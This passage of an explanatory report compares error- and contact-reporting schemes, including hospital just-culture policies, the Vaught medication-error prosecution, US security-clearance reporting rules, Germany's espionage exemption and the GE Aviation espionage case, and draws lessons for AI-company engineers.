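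This draws the line in a different place from the FAA, which excludes deliberate violations from both its waiver for pilots who report to NASA and airlines' ASAPs. Marx objected that people knowingly break rules all the time, often because everyone around them does. He reported that one US airline, which he did not name, had found a knowing violation in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, and that another, also unnamed, had found one in more than half of its pilots' errors. One of the figures came from a private conversation. If they are roughly right, a scheme that excludes every deliberate violation misses many of the reports it needs, or teaches people to write falsely that they followed the procedure.

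Marx later reduced the four kinds of conduct to three. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview for a federal patient-safety website, he described human error as inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit without noticing. At-risk behaviour is taking a shortcut that increases the danger after convincing oneself it is the right thing to do. Reckless behaviour is choosing to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does. Hospitals usually sum up the corresponding responses as console, coach and sanction.

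Many hospitals also use the substitution test, in which reviewers ask whether another person with similar training would have acted differently, given how things looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blame is inappropriate. University of Utah Health's *Tough Safety Calls When to Console Coach or Sanction* describes its version as adapted from Marx, but the test does not appear in his 2001 primer, and Reason credits it to Neil Johnston.

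### One wrong vial and three choices

Suppose a hospital keeps a sedative and a blood-pressure drug in the same drawer, in vials that look alike. Nurses must check the label against the doctor's order at the bedside before injecting any drug. At three in the morning, a nurse picks up the wrong vial and injects it. The patient's blood pressure collapses, and he recovers after a night in intensive care. The drawer, the drug and the harm are the same in each version of this case below.

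In the first version, the nurse reads the label at the bedside but misreads it, which is human error. Her colleagues, shown the two vials, say they could easily have done the same. The manager consoles her. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, rules out any discipline for human error, including counselling, because the person intended neither the act nor the result.

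In the second version, she doesn't read the label at the bedside because she is sure she took the vial from the right slot. Most of the night staff do the same when they are busy. This is at-risk behaviour, so the manager coaches her about how easily the slots get mixed up. The manager also needs to find out why so many of the staff skip the label check, since coaching one nurse will not change what the others do.

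In the third version, a colleague tells her at the bedside that the vial looks wrong. She understands that it may be the wrong drug, but fetching another would delay her break, so she injects it. This is reckless, and few of her colleagues would say they might have done the same. Under Marx's model, the manager should discipline her even if the patient had not been harmed.

Under the decision chart of the University of Maryland Medical System (UMMS), managers should look for a system failure whichever answer they reach. In this example, the hospital should separate the vials in all three cases. If it disciplines the reckless nurse but leaves the drawer as it is, a tired nurse can still pick up the wrong vial.

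Like an airline's committee, the manager depends largely on the reporter's own account of what happened. If the nurse expects trouble for skipping the check, she can say that she misread the label, and the hospital will not learn that its night staff no longer read labels. Marx saw this problem in the case of the mislabelled blood, and asked whether the worker would have told the same story had she known that a deliberate violation could bring discipline. Coaching is a mild enough response that a nurse can admit skipping the check, provided she believes it will stop there.

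Repeated errors are harder to fit into the scheme. Marx thought that someone who keeps making mistakes might have a badly designed job or be under strain at home, and he suggested retraining or moving the person without calling it punishment. This is kinder than discipline, but the pilots who resented extra simulator sessions, and the VA nurse who said managers transferred colleagues for reporting, would probably still regard it as punishment.

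### Who decides what counts as reckless

The substitution test is weakest where a bad habit is common, because a colleague would then have done the same. Marx acknowledged this in the interview, saying that a surgeon who does not scrub before operating is plainly reckless, yet doctors on their rounds follow the federal hand-hygiene standards only about half the time and nobody disciplines them. He saw the same drift in the "time out", the pause in which a surgical team confirms the right patient and site. He warned that if a hospital declared skipping it reckless but then took no action, staff would "call their bluff".

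The category therefore depends partly on what managers have tolerated, and they do not tolerate the same things from everyone. Marx's company surveyed hospital staff about scenarios that included a nurse and a doctor who both failed to clean their hands, and it found "radically different views" of how to hold each of them accountable. He described a strong bias in how doctors and nurses are treated, and another towards judging people by the harm that resulted. The interview includes no numbers, and Marx was selling training meant to correct the problem, though he had little reason to invent a bias among his own clients. PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, about the Minnesota hospital group Fairview Health Services, also describes staff frustrated by leaders' decisions that seemed inconsistent and irrational.

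There is less direct evidence for the objection about race. England's National Health Service publishes a yearly comparison, and in 2019 staff from ethnic minorities were about 1.2 times as likely as white staff to enter formal disciplinary proceedings. This figure covers all discipline, not only decisions about patient safety, and it does not show how managers used any particular test. Still, a written algorithm may not be enough, because the manager has to decide whether a nurse "saw" a risk and may believe one person's account more readily than another's. A hospital could check for this by recording each decision and comparing how similar events were categorized for staff of different ranks and races.

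### What the 2005 Act protects

A hospital's just-culture policy binds only the hospital, but the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 restricts what courts and state licensing boards can obtain. Under the Act, a hospital can send safety reports to a patient safety organisation, a government-listed body that collects and analyses them. These reports, and the analyses and discussions that staff prepare within this system, become "patient safety work product". In general, nobody can subpoena this material or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case, including a licensing board's case against a nurse.

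Under the exception for crimes, a judge may release work product for a criminal case after examining it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a criminal act, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A person who holds work product may also give it to the police voluntarily if they reasonably believe that it relates to a crime and that the police need it. A nurse who reports a mistake to a safety organisation therefore cannot be sure the report will stay secret if someone later calls the mistake a crime. Other exceptions apply when everyone identified consents, when identifying details have been removed, or when a reporter sues over retaliation.

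The Act also does not protect original records. Courts can still obtain, through the usual legal process, a patient's chart, the bills and anything the hospital keeps separately from its safety system. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that reports a hospital must make under state law are also unprotected.

So the Act shields documents that a prosecutor seldom needs. The chart shows which drug the doctor ordered, the dispensing machine records which one the nurse took, colleagues can testify to what they saw, and investigators can question the nurse. Unlike the FAA's policy for pilots, the Act doesn't waive penalties, and it doesn't stop a licensing board from acting on other evidence. If an AI company made a similar promise to an engineer who had answered a foreign client's questions, prosecutors could still use the payment records and messages.

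The Act does bar a hospital from dismissing, demoting or otherwise penalising someone for reporting in good faith, and a reporter it punishes can sue for reinstatement and back pay. This protection covers the report but not the mistake. If a hospital says it dismissed a nurse for a medication error, she has to show that the real reason was her report, which is hard when her manager learned of the error from that report.

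### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

In December 2017 Charlene Murphey, who was 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Doctors ordered Versed, a sedative, to calm her for a scan. RaDonda Vaught, a critical-care nurse who was also supervising a trainee that day, went to get it from an automated cabinet. She typed the first two letters of "Versed", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which lets nurses take drugs that the cabinet does not show for the patient. She typed the letters again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She mixed the powder with liquid, injected it and left. Murphey died a day later, according to *No Jail Time for RaDonda Vaught*, from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses.

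Vaught admitted the mistake the same day, after another nurse noticed the vial. Vanderbilt dismissed her in early January 2018, settled privately with the family, and did not report the error to state and federal regulators, although it should have. EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case* notes that the public did not hear of the death until late 2018, after an anonymous tip had brought in federal inspectors.

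In October 2018 Tennessee's health department decided to take no action against Vaught's licence. Prosecutors charged her in February 2019 with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The department reversed its decision later that year, and the state's nursing board revoked her licence in July 2021. On 25 March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult.

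Vaught faced up to eight years in prison according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RaDonda Vaught gets 3 years probation for fatal medication error*, or up to four according to NewsChannel 5's *Former VUMC nurse RaDonda Vaught sentenced to 3 years supervised probation*. On 13 May, Judge Jennifer Smith sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and granted judicial diversion, which allows a first-time offender who completes probation to have the charges dismissed and the record expunged. Prosecutors accepted probation but had argued against diversion, according to Court TV's *Ex-Nurse Sentenced to Probation in Patient Medication Death* (2022).

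### The prosecution's case

Prosecutors argued that Vaught had passed one warning after another, not that she meant to kill anyone. Boston 25 News (2022) reported that, by her own account, she was "distracted" when she overrode the cabinet's safety feature. Versed comes as a liquid, so finding a powder should have made her stop. The vial carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. She turned it to find the mixing instructions without checking the name, and she did not stay to watch the patient after the injection. A prosecutor compared her to a drunk driver, a comparison Marx also uses to explain recklessness.

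Vaught's lawyer answered that nurses at Vanderbilt used the override every day, partly because a new records system was causing delays. The state's lead investigator testified that Vanderbilt bore heavy responsibility for the death, but prosecutors charged only Vaught.

Reason's method judges each unsafe act separately, and doing so here shows why careful people disagreed about her:

| What Vaught did | A just-culture reading | The prosecution's reading |
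|---|---|---|
| Used the override | At-risk behaviour, because her colleagues did it daily | She bypassed a safeguard without an emergency |
| Picked vecuronium from the list | Human error, made likely by a search on two letters | She ignored the name on the screen |
| Mixed the powder without reading the name | Hard to place, since many nurses would have stopped | She missed the clearest warning of all |
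| Left after the injection | At-risk behaviour if nurses often did so after giving Versed | She lost the chance to save the patient |

The third act, preparing an unfamiliar powder without looking at its name, is the prosecution's best evidence. Plenty of nurses would say they might have used the override, but fewer would say they could have done this. But failing the substitution test does not make someone reckless. In Reason's scheme, the next question is about training and experience, and the worst remaining label is a possible negligent error. Recklessness requires seeing the risk and going ahead anyway, and the evidence suggests that Vaught believed throughout that she was holding Versed. Barbara Olson reached a similar view in *Barbara Olson on using a system of workplace justice to support safety*, an interview published by the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency.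 She saw a series of human errors and at-risk choices, and warned that a terrible outcome makes people assume recklessness.

The jury's acquittal on the reckless homicide charge is consistent with her reading. But criminal negligence requires only that a person should have seen the risk and that missing it was a gross departure from ordinary care. A nurse can therefore be guilty of a felony for conduct that a just-culture hospital would not discipline. The prosecution had a reasonable argument for this, since a hospital's policy exists to encourage reports, whereas criminal law must also serve the patient's family, who never agreed to the policy. The Hospitalist (2022) reported that Murphey's relatives said she would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but that her husband wanted the maximum sentence.

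The 2005 Act would not have changed the result, because it does not cover the cabinet's records, the patient's chart or Vaught's own interview with state investigators, all of which the prosecutors could use. NASA's system would not have helped a pilot in the same position either, because it excludes accidents. None of the schemes described so far promises protection from prosecution to a person who reports a fatal mistake.

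### What nurses, companies and legislators did next

After Vaught's conviction, the American Nurses Association warned that criminal charges would discourage honest reporting, and the American Hospital Association also called prosecution the wrong response to unintentional errors. By the day of sentencing, when nurses gathered outside the court, more than 200,000 people had signed a petition for clemency, according to The Daily Beast's *Nurse RaDonda Vaught Spared Jail Over Fatal Drug Error*. When the judge chose probation, the nurses' association and its Tennessee branch said they were grateful for her leniency, according to American Nurse Journal's *RaDonda Vaught sentenced to three years’ supervised probation*.

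The warning about reporting is plausible but remains a prediction. Testing it would require monthly report counts from many hospitals before and after March 2022, preferably in both Tennessee and states where no prosecutor had brought a similar case. Some nurses may also have concluded from the case that confessing is dangerous, and others that the hospital's silence did Vaught more harm than her confession did.

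Some changes dealt with how nurses search the cabinet for drugs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a charity that studies drug errors, recommended in 2019 that nurses type at least five letters of a drug's name before a cabinet shows any matches. Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, offered that setting from 2020, but hospitals had to switch it on. Its rival BD said in 2022 that it would make the setting standard. Typing "Verse" would not have brought up vecuronium.

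Kentucky's legislature went furthest, passing a law in March 2024 that gives health-care providers immunity from criminal liability for harm arising from their care, except in cases of gross negligence or of wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. The law protects a nurse who misreads a label, but it might not have protected Vaught, because prosecutors would have called her conduct gross negligence, leaving a court to decide. It also does not restrict employers or licensing boards, which had ended her career before the trial began.

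### Whether just-culture policies change anything

Hospitals had widely adopted just culture before Vaught's trial, so its effects should be visible in their records. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, combined a survey of American hospitals with public quality ratings and results from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's staff survey. According to Physician's Weekly (2018), 211 of the 270 hospitals that responded had adopted just culture. Peer review, in which clinicians assess one another's cases, had no greater impact at those hospitals than at the others. Edwards also found no more correlation between just culture and published safety measures than chance would produce.

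This result is disappointing for advocates, but it does not show that the method fails. Only 59 hospitals had not adopted it, so a modest difference would be hard to detect. Each hospital also decided for itself whether it had adopted just culture, which could mean that managers used the algorithm after every event or that someone had attended a course. The 33 hospitals whose respondents rated its impact as strongly positive had somewhat better peer review. The policy may have improved peer review there, or well-run hospitals may be better at both just culture and peer review.

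In AHRQ's 2018 survey, "nonpunitive response to error" scored lowest of any topic, with an average of 47% positive answers. The topic covers how staff expect to be treated after a mistake, including whether they feel their mistakes are held against them. About half the workforce was therefore not reassured after seventeen years of just-culture teaching. This is weak evidence about whether the teaching was at fault, since many staff may have worked for managers who ignored it.

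AHRQ has since rewritten the survey, which now also covers whether staff learn from errors, so newer scores cannot be compared directly with the 47%. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) covered 445 hospitals that submitted results voluntarily, and hospitals that expect to do badly may be less likely to take part. In *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026), the hospital association HASC invited hospitals to submit data collected since July 2024. Those results will all date from after Vaught's trial, but without a comparison group they will not show the trial's effect.

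*The Association Between Organizational Culture and the Ability to Benefit* (2019) surveyed 172 staff at two hospitals before a just-culture training session and again six weeks later. Because staff at both hospitals had the training, the study could not separate the effect of the training from anything else that happened in those weeks. Six weeks is also too short to find out whether managers would keep to the categories after a patient had died. A stronger test would train managers at some hospitals but not others, then follow both groups for years.

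## How security-cleared staff report foreign contacts

Americans with access to classified information must tell a security office, under their own names, when a foreign intelligence officer contacts them, and they can lose their clearance if they don't. These rules are almost the opposite of NASA's reporting system, which pilots can choose not to use, and the FAA cannot punish them for that. But officials designed the clearance rules for the very event that an AI engineer might have to report.

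### Which contacts staff must report

The US Director of National Intelligence sets the reporting rules as Security Executive Agent. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (2017) binds everyone with access to classified information, as well as people in "sensitive positions", who could seriously harm national security even without that access. Contractors, consultants and grant holders have the same duty as officials. The Director signed the directive on 14 December 2016, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Director's office, and it took effect the following June.

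The duty covers much more than meetings with suspected spies:

| What happened | Who must report it |
|---|---|
| Unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service | Everyone covered |
| A continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy | Everyone covered |
| Any unofficial contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information | Everyone covered |
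| An attempt to obtain protected information by elicitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement | Everyone covered |
| Direct involvement in foreign business, or a foreign bank account | Holders of Top Secret clearances and equivalent positions |
| An unusual gain of $10,000 or more | Holders of Top Secret clearances and equivalent positions |

Reportable contact includes relationships that exist only online, but not casual public contact such as a chat with a tourist. Staff must report a planned activity before it starts and anything else as soon as possible afterwards. They also need approval for private trips abroad, and their itinerary must list any planned contacts with foreign governments, companies or citizens.

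Suppose a consultancy in Singapore offers to pay an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for advice. She would probably have to report the offer as involvement in foreign business before accepting it. If the client later asked about classified work, she would have to report that too, with the date, the person's name, the method of contact, the electronic address and the kind of information the client wanted. Unlike the AI engineer who has to confess to warn anyone, she has a duty to report before she has done anything wrong. Her colleagues all report foreign contacts routinely, so her report does not draw attention to her.

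No office removes the employee's name from the report, however. Agencies must share relevant reports with counterintelligence, insider-threat or law-enforcement officials as appropriate. The directive calls for "appropriate protections for privacy and civil liberties" but does not restrict using a report as evidence against the person who made it.

An approach about commercial secrets may also fall partly outside the rules. The duty to report elicitation covers classified information and other information "specifically prohibited by law from disclosure". An export-controlled diagram presumably qualifies, but an AI company's unreleased training method less clearly does. A cleared employee would still have to report the contact if she suspected that a foreign intelligence service was involved, but recruiters who use a cover company work hard to prevent that suspicion.

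The directive also requires staff to report colleagues for unexplained affluence, heavy debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, criminal conduct, unwillingness to follow security rules, and apparent mental health problems that might affect their ability to protect secrets. The veterans' nurse who thought it "cruel" to write up a colleague's close call would have found this duty far worse, because such a report can end a career.

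Staff who fail to comply with the directive may face administrative action, up to the loss of their clearance. The directive sets no fine or prison term for failing to report, but people whose work requires a clearance generally lose their job if they lose the clearance.

### Contractors must pass the reports on

Most AI companies are private firms, so the rules for defence contractors are the closest comparison. eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies Directive 3 to those contractors. Defense Department contractors had to comply from 24 August 2021, with a later deadline for the rules on private travel, according to *32 CFR Part 117 NISPOM Rule* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees them.

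An employee usually reports to the company's facility security officer. The company must then tell the overseeing agency about suspicious contacts with its cleared staff, including any sign that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting one of them. It must report anyone who seeks classified information without authority, "regardless of nationality". If the company learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at one of its sites, it must also report promptly to the nearest FBI field office. It may telephone first, but must follow up in writing and send the overseeing agency a copy.

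A single report can reach the employer, the agency and the FBI with the employee's name attached. In an airline's ASAP, the employer also reads the report but promises not to use it for discipline. The contractor rule contains no such promise.

Employees can report suspicious conversations without going through their employer. In a 2021 leaflet, DCSA tells them to contact either the facility security officer or one of the agency's own counterintelligence representatives. Its examples include a contact who is curious about co-workers and one who asks the employee to break company policy. However, the agency is not a third-party receiver of reports, because it also decides whether defence contractors' staff keep their clearances.

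Contractors must also have a graduated scale of discipline for employees who break the security rules or handle classified material negligently. They must track violations by cleared staff to spot patterns of carelessness or a possible insider threat. When a company finds someone responsible for a violation, its final report must state whether the person acted deliberately, was negligent, or showed a recent or recurring pattern of poor judgment. These categories resemble those in a just-culture policy, but the consequences are harsher. A hospital manager who follows Marx's model checks whether a badly designed job is causing repeated mistakes, whereas the contractor reports the pattern to the government.

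Companies and colleagues who inform in confidence get firmer protection than the employee who reports an approach. A company must report credible adverse information about its cleared staff, but not rumour or innuendo, and courts since *Becker v. Philco* (1967) have shielded companies from defamation claims over these required reports. If the government expressly promised confidentiality to a colleague who informed on an employee, the Privacy Act allows it to withhold from that employee any information that would identify the colleague.

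### What prompt reporting is worth in a clearance review

An honest report can still help the person who makes it. Adjudicators, the officials who decide who may keep a clearance, follow Directive 4, also from the Security Executive Agent (2017). It lists thirteen areas of concern, each with conditions that may disqualify a person and others that could mitigate the concern. Adjudicators weigh these conditions together, an approach the directive calls the "whole-person concept".

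Imagine three cleared engineers whom the same fake consultancy approaches.

The first reports the message the same day. Her report counts in her favour, because prompt compliance with the rules on reporting "contacts, requests, or threats" from abroad is a mitigating condition. She may need it, because the list also counts against a person any indication that a foreign country's representatives are trying to make them more vulnerable to pressure. A foreign service can therefore raise a security concern about someone just by approaching them.

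The second employee answers questions for a fee, realises a week later who is paying, and reports it before anyone asks. Adjudicators should consider that he came forward voluntarily and whether he answered their questions fully. If he had concealed the work, a prompt, good-faith effort to correct this before being confronted also counts in his favour. The factors against him are his dealings with a suspected foreign agent, the release of his employer's proprietary information and perhaps a broken commitment to his employer.

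The third does the same but doesn't report it, and investigators find the payments. Failure to report a foreign association is itself a possible ground for disqualification, and he has lost the benefit of coming forward. Lying to a security official would be another possible ground.

The second engineer has a better case than the third, but he cannot know the result in advance. The adjudicator may suspend his clearance during the review, recommend revoking it, or let him keep it, perhaps with a warning that another incident could end it. The directive lists conditions that "could" mitigate a concern, but adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The engineer may have access to review proceedings under an executive order. However, he could not hold the government to the directive's conditions in court, the way Richard Boeta held the FAA to its waiver, because the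 directive creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to refuse a clearance.

Even a favourable decision covers only the clearance. It does not bind a prosecutor, and it does not oblige the employer to keep him.

The government has good reason to keep this discretion. A pilot who reports misreading an altimeter is no more dangerous the following week, but an engineer whose brother is held by a foreign security service remains open to pressure however honestly she reports it. If the government had promised to leave her access untouched, it might have to choose between keeping that promise and protecting its secrets. However, the discretion also weakens the incentive to report, because the people with the most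 to disclose are the least able to predict what will happen if they do.

### Australia's simpler test

The Australian Government Contact Reporting Scheme requires government staff to report contact with a foreign official or other foreign national if it seems suspicious, unusual or persistent, or if it becomes ongoing. Their agency's security staff pass the reports to ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, which runs the scheme.

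An employee can apply this test without knowing whether the other person works for an intelligence service, and a short list is easier to remember than Directive 3 with its appendix. However, the test depends more on the employee's suspicions. A flattering recruiter who asks for a CV may not seem suspicious, but the American rule on exchanging personal information would cover the conversation if the recruiter was known to be foreign. Like the American rules, the Australian scheme relies on a duty to report and has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver.

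### Germany's promise not to punish

German law goes further than either country's. Section 98(2) of the Criminal Code exempts some people who have worked for a foreign power from punishment if they stop and report it. Section 98 punishes people who work for a foreign power to obtain or pass on state secrets, and people who merely declare themselves willing to. Section 99 more broadly punishes intelligence work for a foreign secret service against Germany, whatever the information, and section 99(3) extends the exemption to this offence.

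The promise has two levels:

- If the offender voluntarily stops and discloses what they know to a public office, the court may reduce the penalty or impose none.
- If the foreign power or its intermediary pushed the offender into the activity, there is no penalty under the section, provided that the person "voluntarily abandons the activity and immediately discloses" what they know.

The second level is close to true immunity, because the court has no choice once the conditions are met. The published English translation describes the offender as "forced" into the activity, but the German verb, *gedrängt*, is nearer to "pressed". It might therefore cover persistent pressure short of a threat, although a court would have to decide how much pressure is enough.

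The exemption covers only punishment for the offence itself, so a person who had betrayed a state secret could still face a treason charge. It does not stop an employer from dismissing someone. Reporting only to the employer would probably not qualify, because the law requires disclosure to a public office. The guaranteed exemption in section 98 also excludes especially serious cases.

Many people who fear that they have committed this offence have not. *Geheimdienstliche Agententätigkeit (§ 99 StGB)* (2006), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, explains that people are not guilty if a foreign service merely draws information out of them during normal contacts. The offence is committed by someone who recognises that the recruiter is gathering intelligence, or accepts that they may be, and then cooperates actively enough to count as a collaborator. An engineer in Germany who answered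 a few questions in good faith would probably have committed no offence under section 99. If she guessed the recruiter's purpose and kept answering, she would need the exemption.

Legislators drew the line there in 1968 because of the division of Germany. Under the previous law, a politician, trade unionist, athlete or businessman with official contacts in East Germany risked prosecution for espionage, since the East German secret service might be involved in almost any such contact. The new offence required closer involvement in the service's work, but it no longer required the information to be secret, on the theory that intelligence services learn a lot by combining many harmless details. Critics found some of the results absurd, and the paper mentions their example of a church sexton in Lower Bavaria who had told an East German the opening hours of his church.

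Parliament recently raised the penalty for the offence but kept the exemption. The *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), a law of 20 March 2026, raised the ordinary penalty under section 99 from at most five years in prison or a fine to between six months and ten years in prison. In less serious cases the old maximum still applies. In its bill, the government cited the changed geopolitical threat as the reason. The law replaced only the first two paragraphs of section 99, so the third still refers to section 98(2). The same law also mentions the exemption expressly in rules on who is too unreliable to hold a weapon or explosives permit.

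The change makes the exemption more valuable because it can now spare people a heavier punishment. But the law also created a new offence, section 87a, which covers intentional unlawful acts committed in Germany on the orders of a foreign state body. It carries up to five years in prison and has no exemption for people who come forward. An engineer who copied files on such orders might escape punishment under section 99 but still face it under section 87a. Section 87a applies only where no other provision carries a heavier penalty, so courts may have to decide how the two sections interact.

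There appears to be no public count of the people who have used the exemption. Successful uses would be hard to find, because cases that end without a penalty after a quiet disclosure seldom reach an open trial. The provision shows that a state can keep such a promise in its espionage law for more than half a century, but it is not evidence that the promise leads people to come forward.

### Whether cleared staff comply

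American contractors report suspicious contacts to the government. *Suspicious Contacts*, guidance from the industrial security group FISWG, puts the value of these reports at a "very high level" because they help the Defense Department learn how foreign collectors work and what they want. Officials then use the reports to warn government and industry, much as NASA uses pilots' reports. DCSA also publishes assessments, based on contractors' reports, of which regions seek which technologies.

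The number of reports cannot show how many cleared staff comply, because nobody knows how many approaches took place. The total also rises when spies send more emails, when companies improve their training or when more firms receive clearances. Companies file the reports, so an employee who tells a negligent security officer may never appear in the total. One email caught by a firm's spam filter could count as much as an engineer's account of a six-month friendship. A better measure would be how often the target had already reported an approach that was discovered in some other way.

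There is more evidence about reporting on colleagues. In the early 2000s researchers at PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, found that supervisors and co-workers seldom reported one another. People were willing to report conduct with an obvious link to espionage, such as handing classified documents to a foreigner, but not a colleague's drinking or other personal troubles. The researchers then drew up a short list of behaviours that plainly matter to counterintelligence. Directive 3, issued more than a decade later, still includes debt, alcohol and mental health in its list.

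This finding concerns what people will do to others and may not apply to what they will disclose about themselves. A rough calculation shows when the penalty for silence is enough to motivate self-reporting. Let *R* be the harm a person expects from reporting, *S* the harm they expect if they stay silent and the authorities find out, and *p* the chance that the authorities do. A person who considers only their own interests reports when *R* is smaller than *p* × *S*. If reporting would do them half as much harm as discovery, they report only when the chance of discovery is above 50%.

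Directive 3 raises *S* by punishing silence, and Directive 4 lowers *R* by an amount nobody can predict. For someone who has only received a message, *R* is already small and reporting is easy. For someone who has taken money, *R* may include prosecution, and the threat of losing a clearance adds little to what that person already fears. Germany's exemption lowers *R* directly, but it doesn't protect the person's job or change how the employer reacts. People also report out of loyalty or alarm, which the calculation leaves out.

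### The GE Aviation engineer and Xu Yanjun

An American case shows what can happen when the target of an approach does not report it. GE Aviation, which makes aircraft engines in Ohio, had developed composite fan blades and casings that its competitors could not match. In March 2017 a university in Nanjing invited one of its engineers to give a talk in China. He went, apparently without telling GE about the talk, and spoke at the university that June. There he met Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, who used a false name and claimed to represent a science association. The engineer's hosts paid him $3,500 for expenses and the presentation.

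The engineer did not report any of this. The FBI learned about the trip and went to GE, and agents questioned him at work in November 2017. By then he had taken money from a foreign intelligence officer and had probably broken company rules, but he and Xu had not yet discussed the material Xu most wanted. The engineer agreed to cooperate.

From then on, the FBI and GE decided what the engineer sent. In January 2018 Xu asked for information about specifications and design. The engineer emailed him a two-page document with a warning that it contained proprietary information. Xu then sent technical questions about the blade casing and asked for a directory of the files on the engineer's work computer. They arranged to meet in Europe so that Xu could copy more in person. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018, and Belgium extradited him that October. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in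 November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. A year later the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The prosecution concerned trade secrets rather than classified information, so the engineer resembles an AI researcher more closely than most people in espionage cases do. If he had held a clearance, he would have had to list the university on his itinerary and get approval before he flew, giving a security officer a chance to ask who was paying. If he had told GE about the invitation in March, he would have had nothing to confess, and the FBI might have begun the same operation eight months earlier.

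Prosecutors do not appear to have charged him. That was their choice, since no American rule had promised him leniency for cooperating. Nothing obliged GE to keep him either. He cooperated only after agents had found him, so the case cannot show whether a promise like Germany's would have brought him forward sooner. It does show why investigators might want to offer one, since an employee whom a foreign officer already trusts can lead the FBI to that officer, which a dismissed or frightened employee cannot do.

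In November 2024, two years after Xu was sentenced, the United States released him early in a prisoner exchange with China. Anyone with relatives in China who is deciding whether to help in a similar case has to consider that Xu went back.

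## What the schemes have in common and where they differ

Security-cleared staff report foreign contacts because the rules require it, while pilots report mistakes partly because doing so can save their licences. The comparison below includes these two arrangements and six others, among them the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which covers workers at some American railroads.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | Who can punish | What is promised, and by whom | What is excluded | Is the reporter known? | What comes back | Did people report? |
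|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's own programme, 1975 | FAA | FAA, employer | FAA: no penalty for anyone involved | Crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence | To the FAA | Little, as it closed within months | Few |
| ASRS | NASA | FAA, employer | FAA: no use of the report, and no penalty on four conditions | Crimes, accidents; deliberate acts lose the waiver | To NASA, for a few weeks | Alerts, newsletter, public database | 106,087 reports in 2023 |
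| Airline ASAPs | Airline, then a committee with the FAA and usually the union | Airline, FAA | FAA: no action. Airline: no discipline based on the report | The "Big Five", intentional or reckless acts | To the airline's programme manager | Committee's decision, training, local fixes | 2,079 reports from charter and business operators in 2025 |
| VA's NASA system | NASA | Hospital, licensing board | VA: no use of the report for discipline | Crimes; other deliberate acts case by case | To NASA, for a few weeks | Newsletter, bulletins | About 750 reports in six years |
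| VA hospitals' own system | Hospital's safety manager | Hospital, licensing board | VA: blame only for intentionally unsafe acts | Crimes, deliberate acts, abuse, drink and drugs | Usually, within the hospital | Local fixes, often not announced | Hundreds of thousands, many of them routine |
| Just-culture hospitals | Manager or safety office | Hospital, licensing board, prosecutor | Hospital: no discipline for error | Recklessness, crimes | Usually | Varies | No count |
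| Contact reporting | Employer's security officer or an agency | Agency, employer, prosecutor | Nobody promises protection; prompt reporting counts in the person's favour | Not applicable | Yes | Warnings to industry | Unknown |
| C3RS | NASA, then a review team | Railroad, regulator | Railroad: no discipline | Set by each railroad's agreement | To NASA | Local fixes, results announced to staff | Varied between sites |

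The counts are not a fair way to rank the schemes, because the workforces differ in size and the hospitals log routine falls, which have no equivalent in aviation. They do show two clear failures, the FAA's 1975 programme and the VA's NASA system. Even in schemes called anonymous, somebody usually knows the reporter's name at first.

### What earned people's trust

Other industries most often wanted to copy the independent receiver. Having one does not guarantee reports, since the VA's nurses hardly wrote to NASA. According to Finlayson and Ims, several private and company-sponsored reporting projects before the ASRS also drew little response from pilots, who feared legal consequences. The private bodies could not themselves have suspended anyone's licence. An independent receiver is also not strictly necessary, since airline staff send ASAP reports to their employer.

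Who handles the reports may affect what people write more than how many write. Finlayson and Ims considered a reporting programme run by the nuclear utilities' own institute, in which reports would pass through the plant's managers first. They expected that with each reviewer "the abrasive edges of fact in reports would be continually polished away". NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* similarly warns that companies running their own programmes may be tempted to suppress information that shows them in a bad light.

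The evidence for a waiver is also mixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Safety Reporting System. Final evaluation results* (1986), a study by Finlayson and R. D. Newton, reports that ASRS staff credited the FAA's waiver with about half of their reports. This estimate is an impression, not a survey of motives, but if it is right, the other half would have come without a waiver. The FAA's 1975 programme failed even though it offered a broader waiver than pilots have now.

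A waiver helps only against a penalty that the reporter fears. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually punished utilities and seldom individual operators, so a waiver from it would have done little for most operators. Those whom Finlayson and Newton interviewed were more afraid of their managers. Some managers had promised that reporting a mistake would not cost anyone a job, but operators believed they would eventually suffer if their names were linked to one. American Airlines' pilots were in a similar position. The FAA had waived its penalties, but the airline could still discipline them on its own evidence.

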